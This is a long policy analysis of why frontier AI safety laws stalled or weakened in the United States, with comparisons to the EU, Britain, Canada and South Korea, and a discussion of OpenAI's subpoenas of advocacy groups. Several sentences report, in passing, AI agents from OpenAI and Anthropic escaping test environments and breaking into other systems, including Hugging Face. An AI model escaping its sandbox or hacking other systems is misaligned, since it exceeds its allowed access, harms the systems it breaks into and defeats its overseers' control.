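Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It won unanimous support in committee, according to the payments and technology news site PYMNTS. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Officials had spoken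 to Fiefia several times in the preceding weeks and told him no amendment would help, according to *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, in the newsletter Model Republic.

Utah's House majority leader then moved to put the bill on hold, and it never got a final vote. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), the House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Fiefia blamed the White House for the outcome in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

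This is good process-tracing evidence because the objection came first and reached people who controlled the bill, the bill then stopped, and the sponsor explained why. It is harder to show that HB 286 would have passed without the objection, since bills with unanimous committee support can still fail. But News From The States reported that Utah's legislature was advancing other AI bills at the time, on chatbots and deepfakes, so a general dislike of AI rules and a shortage of time are not very convincing alternative explanations.

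It is less clear that anyone was afraid, since the memo contained no threat. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Legislators may have found those concerns persuasive, but it is more likely that Republican leaders did not want to defy a Republican president over one bill and that the broadband money gave them another reason for caution.

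Supporters of HB 286 pointed out that the December order exempted child safety, but the exemption covers only the law that the White House would propose to Congress. It does not restrict the task force or the funding conditions. The White House had separately said that it would not target state laws protecting children, which is harder to reconcile with the memo. Fiefia had argued for his bill with the story of a teenager who used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, so this was another bill that failed despite being presented as a child-safety measure.

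### What other states did

Axios reported in April that White House officials were also calling legislators in Republican-led states other than Utah to get them to change AI bills, but it did not name the states. Any bills that legislators quietly softened after such a call would be missing from the known cases.

Utah dropped a frontier AI bill and Colorado repealed a broader AI law, but New York and Illinois went ahead with frontier laws. Six states, including Colorado, passed laws on chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry and civic groups, told the AP that states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025 and that Republicans had written some of them.

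Colorado is the hardest of these cases to interpret, because federal pressure may have sped up a retreat that was already under way. Legislators postponed the state's AI law in August 2025, months before the executive order, because they could not agree how to fix it. After the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July.

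In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order. She had insisted on weaker terms, but they followed California's, and she could have vetoed the bill if she had feared the order. Illinois's legislature passed its audit law almost unanimously, with Republican votes. The law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent."

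Republican-led Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska were among the states that passed chatbot laws. That is only weak evidence of defiance, because the White House had said it would leave alone state laws protecting children from chatbots. So far, a direct message to legislators in the President's own party seems to have worked better than a formal threat to every state's funding.

### Companies before and after February 2026

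Anthropic did not become quieter about AI legislation after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026. It had endorsed SB 53 the year before, and it endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before the bill passed in May, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Its lobbying spending also rose in the second quarter. But Anthropic had already been punished and may have felt that it had little left to lose, so whether the designation frightened other AI companies away from legislation matters more.

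OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, although it had plenty to lose, including a new Pentagon deal, and the President's order against state AI laws was in force. A company scared of the administration would hardly have supported the strictest state law then. The endorsement came before OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July, so it is better evidence than the company's September appeal for mandatory federal rules, which the breach may have prompted. Still, the endorsement may have been less defiant than it looks if OpenAI wanted similar state laws as a step towards a national standard, which the White House also wanted.

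It is harder to tell whether threats deterred Google and Meta. Both took a position on SB 1047 in 2024, but trade groups did much of the public arguing against SB 315. Large companies often leave unpopular arguments to trade groups, so this is poor evidence that Google and Meta were afraid.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it held back on legislation because of what happened to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that none did, since a company that had held back would have good reason to keep quiet. Such caution is also more likely to affect military contracts than legislative campaigns, and a developer could drop a limit on military use without outsiders learning of it.

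### OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaigners came under pressure from a company rather than the government. In early August 2025, while California legislators were still amending SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, a three-person nonprofit that supported the bill, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). These legal demands for evidence were part of OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing over its plans to restructure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a similar pair.

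Calvin made the subpoenas public in October, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the company instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring (Fortune, 2025).

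OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know about possible ties to competitors. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode and that delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks in place of its own rules, which many supporters of the bill would call opposition.

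OpenAI could reasonably ask who funded a group that had weighed in on a lawsuit against it, and American courts allow broad requests for documents. But Calvin said the subpoena also demanded everything Encode had on SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Those documents might have revealed coordination with Musk, but would more certainly have revealed how Encode had campaigned for the law and whom it had talked to.

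Both groups kept criticising OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a new coding model, and that Calvin publicly rejected the company's defence. Encode had free legal help, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A small group without that help might have given up. Legislative staff or OpenAI employees may also have become warier of writing to campaigners once they knew that OpenAI might obtain the messages, and the campaigners could not easily know about messages that people decided not to send.

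### Which came first

The table compares the main setbacks for AI legislation with the threats that preceded them.

| Setback | Date | Threats already made |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes no AI safety law | 2023 and 2024 | None of those described here |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | September 2024 | None of those described here |
| California legislators narrow SB 53 | July to September 2025 | Subpoenas; launch of the Leading the Future super PAC |
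| New York cuts the RAISE Act's fines and release ban | December 2025 | The above, and the executive order in the same month |
| Utah's House shelves HB 286 | Early 2026 | The above, and the White House memo |
| Senate talks stall | September 2026 | All of the above, and Anthropic's designation |

Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, the strongest frontier AI bill that any state legislature has passed, while Biden was President. The Trump administration's threats, the subpoenas and Leading the Future all came later, so they cannot explain the veto. The veto shaped later laws, because Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 to be acceptable to Newsom, and New York then copied much of SB 53. The Associated Press also attributed the states' move towards narrower bills to earlier vetoes by governors who thought broad rules were too hard on the industry.

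The timing of the later setbacks is consistent with deterrence but doesn't show that it happened. The subpoenas came while legislators were deleting SB 53's audit requirements, but according to the committee's own analysis, legislators did so to address business opposition, and Encode was campaigning for the bill rather than writing it. In the Senate, the recorded disagreements were about testing and state laws. For deterrence to explain the outcome there, at least one senator must have wanted a stronger bill and backed away out of fear, and none has said so.

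### How to find a bill nobody wrote

The rise in state AI bills doesn't prove that the executive order had no effect. Bill counts don't include bills that legislators decided not to write, so the number might have risen faster without the order.

A researcher could test whether the threat deterred lawmakers by comparing states that expected a large share of the broadband money with otherwise similar states that expected very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group introduced 10% more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, while the second introduced 40% more. The national total would still rise, but the first group would have about 21% fewer bills than if it had kept pace with the second (1.10 ÷ 1.40 = 0.79), and the threat would be a plausible reason. The researcher would also have to compare the content of the bills, because a nervous legislator may write a weaker bill instead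 of none.

Legislators also tend to ask staff lawyers to draft a bill before they introduce it, so abandoned drafts could show where a sponsor gave up, although many legislatures keep them confidential. Interviewing sponsors who have left office might be more practical, since they have less to fear. So much is known about Utah mainly because Fiefia was willing to talk.

Evidence on whether threats deterred companies may come from Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Pentagon's relationships with frontier developers influenced its decisions. They may also examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom. The law firm advised that, before January, companies review their past dealings with government. Internal emails could show whether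 executives discussed staying out of legislation after February 2026. Nothing now public shows this.

### Threats that backfire

Pressure can also create opposition. Republican legislators responded to the Utah memo with a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" about officials who pressed states to abandon AI bills, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, attacked the White House for trying to defeat a modest bill. OpenAI's subpoenas brought a three-person nonprofit national press coverage, and Leading the Future's attacks made Alex Bores famous.

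None of this saved HB 286, and attention does little for a campaign unless it changes a vote. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). This suggests that the President had not frightened them off the subject. But OpenAI's models had broken into another company two months earlier, and warnings of extinction had been in the news all month, so the attorneys general had stronger reasons to write than resentment of an executive order whose main deadlines had passed in March.

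## What other countries show

All the evidence so far comes from the United States, where party conflict, heavy lobbying, a slow legislature and a hostile president occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Other countries have only some of these conditions. If American partisanship or retaliation were the main reason for weak rules, governments elsewhere should have passed stronger ones. If industry influence were the main reason, rules should weaken wherever the same companies lobby.

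The European Union and South Korea have binding laws for developers of powerful AI models. Britain's government promised such a law but has not introduced one, and Canada's bill died in 2025.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about particular uses of AI. It put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models, which people can use for nearly anything. Legislators then had to decide what to do about those models.

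OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in risky ways. Perrigo (2023) found in Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the European Parliament's text left out earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The Parliament instead gave these models a separate list of duties. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then took the remark back within days.

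National governments posed a more serious challenge. In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, as Bertuzzi (2023) reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*. France had a company to protect in Mistral, a Paris developer founded that spring. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Trojan horses* (2024) that Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had also served the interests of the large American companies. Cédric O's move from government to Mistral is a much clearer example of the revolving door than any in the American record on safety bills. But President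 Macron already wanted a French AI industry, so he may have needed little persuading.

The three governments mostly lost. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and does not exempt developers with low revenue.

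In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. It asks them to use outside evaluators in many cases and to report theft of a model's weights within five days, even if no one has been hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. The drafters dropped large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but kept weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. People who fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could fairly cite this change.

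The table compares the main demands for lighter rules with what happened.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default | Granted, but the Act gave them duties of their own |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct with no penalties at first | Binding duties and fines |
| US government, April 2025 | No code of practice in its draft form | The Commission published the code in July |
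| More than 40 European companies, July 2025 | A two-year pause for high-risk uses and general-purpose models | A 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models |

The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, four months after it had publicly ruled out a pause. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and national governments gave their final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and some have until August 2028, but their duties stay the same (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The package also simplified compliance for smaller organisations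 and banned AI tools that make fake nude images (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, since the Commission changed its mind after the companies asked for one. But European standards bodies were also late in writing the technical standards that high-risk systems were supposed to follow. The details favour this second explanation. The companies wanted the rules paused for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but they got a pause only for high-risk systems, which lacked standards, and not for general-purpose models, which already had their code. The delay did not satisfy everyone who wanted lighter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the Act still overregulated high-risk systems.

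The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe up to $300 million, which is 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

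It is still uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers. Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) mentions lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest of these laws does not cover the incidents that most alarmed legislators in 2026.

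### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for Britain's July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats, but more than two years later the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Gridlock cannot explain why, because a government with a majority that large can pass almost any bill it wants.

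The explanations for its absence kept changing:

- In July 2024 the government pulled the bill at the last minute from the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, and gave no reason, according to Nover, in *From Sunak to Starmer*.
- In early 2025 fear of a backlash from the new American administration had repeatedly delayed it, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported. The bill would have made companies submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing.
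- In June 2025 ministers wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright, according to the Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill*.
- In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported his argument that copyright law and a shortage of data centres already prevented anyone from building superintelligence in Britain.
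- On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a law could cost Britain access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

Narayan's argument is the weakest of these. A lawyer whom Breese quoted said it overstated the law, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but are not banned from doing so. The argument also doesn't account for models that companies train in California and sell in London.

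The reasons changed but the outcome did not, so it makes sense to look for a cause that was present throughout. A wish for economic growth probably was, whereas fear of President Trump was not, because the first delay came four months before his election. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It said the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while also taking important steps on national security.

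Disbelief in the danger is a poor explanation for Britain's lack of a law, at least by late 2026, when safety campaigners had largely convinced the government of the risk. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took over from Keir Starmer that summer, told MPs on 30 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wanted an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Six days after Burnham's statement, Reynolds rejected even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

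Britain's dependence on foreign developers explains this combination better. The AI Security Institute tests models before release because companies let it. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said the government had spent recent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to keep that access. Officials feared that a new regulator could end the access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relayed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treated the same dependence as a reason to legislate. The committee wanted legal powers over access to new models and disclosure of incidents because voluntary cooperation guarantees neither.

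This dependence gives companies influence even without lobbying. If ministers already worry that a developer might withhold a model, no developer has to threaten to do so. This influence would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires intent, but it could have the same effect on the law as capture.

Europe offers some evidence on whether the worry is justified. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of new British powers, cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the Act may have added about four percentage points, or more if companies treat Europe as one market and hold back British releases because of EU law. Developers still sold most of their models under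 the strictest law in the world. Ministers could reply that Britain is a much smaller market and easier to skip, and that companies give government testers early access as a favour, which they can withdraw more easily than they can give up European customers.

The government has sought some powers less directly. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would help it understand AI incidents and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith thought the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world if an essential service relied on their models. If Smith is right, the amendment is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position in December.

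### Canada and South Korea

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but left the government to define most of them later. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. In late 2023 the minister responsible proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems.

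A parliamentary committee was still studying Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which killed every unfinished government bill. Technology companies had wanted AIDA narrowed, but they did not control the timing of Trudeau's resignation. Many civil society groups also disliked the bill and had asked the government to withdraw it because the government had consulted the public so little. AIDA therefore seems to have failed because of ordinary bad timing, although a more popular bill might have passed in the two and a half years available.

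Companies' influence better explains what the next government did. Prime Minister Mark Carney could have reintroduced the bill after winning the April 2025 election. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, instead wanted to avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", the Canadian Press reported in *New AI minister says Canada won't 'over-index' on AI regulation* (2025). Solomon also thought acting alone would be ineffective while the United States and China had little interest in constraints, much as Reynolds later argued in Britain. Lobbying could have encouraged this view, but so could Canada's weak economy and its trade dispute with Washington.

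South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached the President, who had declared martial law on 3 December. Even severe party conflict, then, does not always stop an AI law. The bill may have avoided the conflict because it also aimed to promote the AI industry, which both main parties wanted.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents. Other sections cover labels on AI-generated material and the use of AI in areas such as medical care and lending.

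South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is too small to matter to a large American developer. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The government then announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, so the grace period was still running in December 2026. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, but they were mostly worried about the law's other sections, since very few of them could afford to train a model above the safety threshold.

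### What each account predicted

The table gives what each explanation for weak American law would lead us to expect abroad.

| Account | European Union | Britain | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies weaken the rules | Diluted law, then delays | No law or a light one | No law or a light one | No law or a light one |
| Large companies seek strict rules as a barrier | Large developers push for a strict law | Same | Same | Same |
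| American partisanship or retaliation | Strong law | Strong law | Strong law | Strong law |
| Safety language puts legislators off | Law passes, since it began with product safety and rights | No law, since catastrophe dominated the debate | Law passes, since it began with bias and other present harms | Law passes, since it also promotes industry |
| Ordinary legislative obstacles | Slow progress, since 27 governments and a parliament negotiate | Law passes easily | Minority government may run out of time | Political crisis stalls the law |
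| What happened | Binding duties, with large fines since August 2026; rules for high-risk uses delayed | No frontier law | Bill died in January 2025 | Law with very small fines, not yet imposed |

American partisanship is the weakest explanation, because only one of the four jurisdictions outside the United States has a strong law. It cannot be the main reason that such laws are rare, though it may still be the main reason that Congress has not passed one. The explanation based on ordinary obstacles fits Europe and Canada but not Britain or South Korea.

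The entry-barrier account also fits the European evidence poorly. OpenAI lobbied for lighter treatment, and Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Mistral objected to strict rules, as a smaller rival would be expected to, but it was on the same side as the large companies that were supposed to benefit from them.

The claim that companies weaken rules seems to match the outcomes best, but its predictions were also the easiest to meet. It predicted no law or a light one, which is what most countries have on most new subjects, including those where nobody lobbied. Europe is a harder test because the lobbying there was heavy and well documented. Birhane and colleagues drew many of their examples of attempted capture from the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The companies and their allied governments changed how the Act classified models and probably helped delay some of it,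 but they did not stop it from imposing binding duties on frontier developers.

The account based on safety language gets three of the four right, better than its record in California. But it is easy to describe a law's original purpose in a way that fits the result. The AI Act's history also suggests a different reason for its success. Its sponsors added the rules for frontier models to a large bill already moving through the legislature, so they never needed a majority for those rules alone. Canada's government tried something similar, but the privacy bill it used moved too slowly.

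The size of the market may matter more than any of these. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the EU can impose strict rules on foreign companies because its market is too valuable for them to leave. This fits Europe's large fines and the caution of Britain and Canada. South Korea has a smaller market than Britain and still passed a law, but the penalties are so low that no developer would leave over it. The United States has the largest market and is home to most of the companies, so fear of losing access to their models cannot explain why Congress has not acted.

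### Pressure from Washington

These four cases are not independent of one another or of the United States. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 to a study of marriage customs because some of the societies in it might have copied each other. If British ministers delayed their bill because of Washington, the delay is partly a result of American politics, and Britain is not a fully separate case.

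The Trump administration has tried to influence foreign rules since its first weeks. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President Vance urged "our European friends in particular" to look at AI with optimism (City AM, *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*). The following month Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that Britain might be delaying its AI safety bill to align with the administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*). In April American diplomats pressed the Commission and several European governments to reject the draft code of practice. In August the President threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

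Most of this pressure was about taxes, online speech and competition rules, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Having just given up revenue to save the talks, Canada would be unlikely to start another dispute over AI audits. South Korea promised in a November 2025 trade statement that its rules for digital services would not discriminate against American companies, though the statement did not single out the AI Basic Act.

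The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The EU and South Korea passed their laws before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the delays to Europe's high-risk rules and South Korea's fines came afterwards. However, Britain's first delay and AIDA's failure came before his return. The Commission also published its code despite American objections, and its enforcement powers took effect on time. American pressure seems to have discouraged new laws more than it undid existing ones, but this conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases.

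The same companies also lobby in all four places, and they can use a strict law abroad to argue for a lighter one at home. OpenAI, for example, had already signed the European code when it asked California to accept other frameworks in place of the state's rules.

Several governments that have held back say they are waiting for others. Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that Britain would "legislate wherever necessary" but that no single country could meet the challenges alone. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails only if the United States and China take part. If Congress required independent testing before release and Britain still did not, fear of losing access to American models could no longer explain Britain's inaction.
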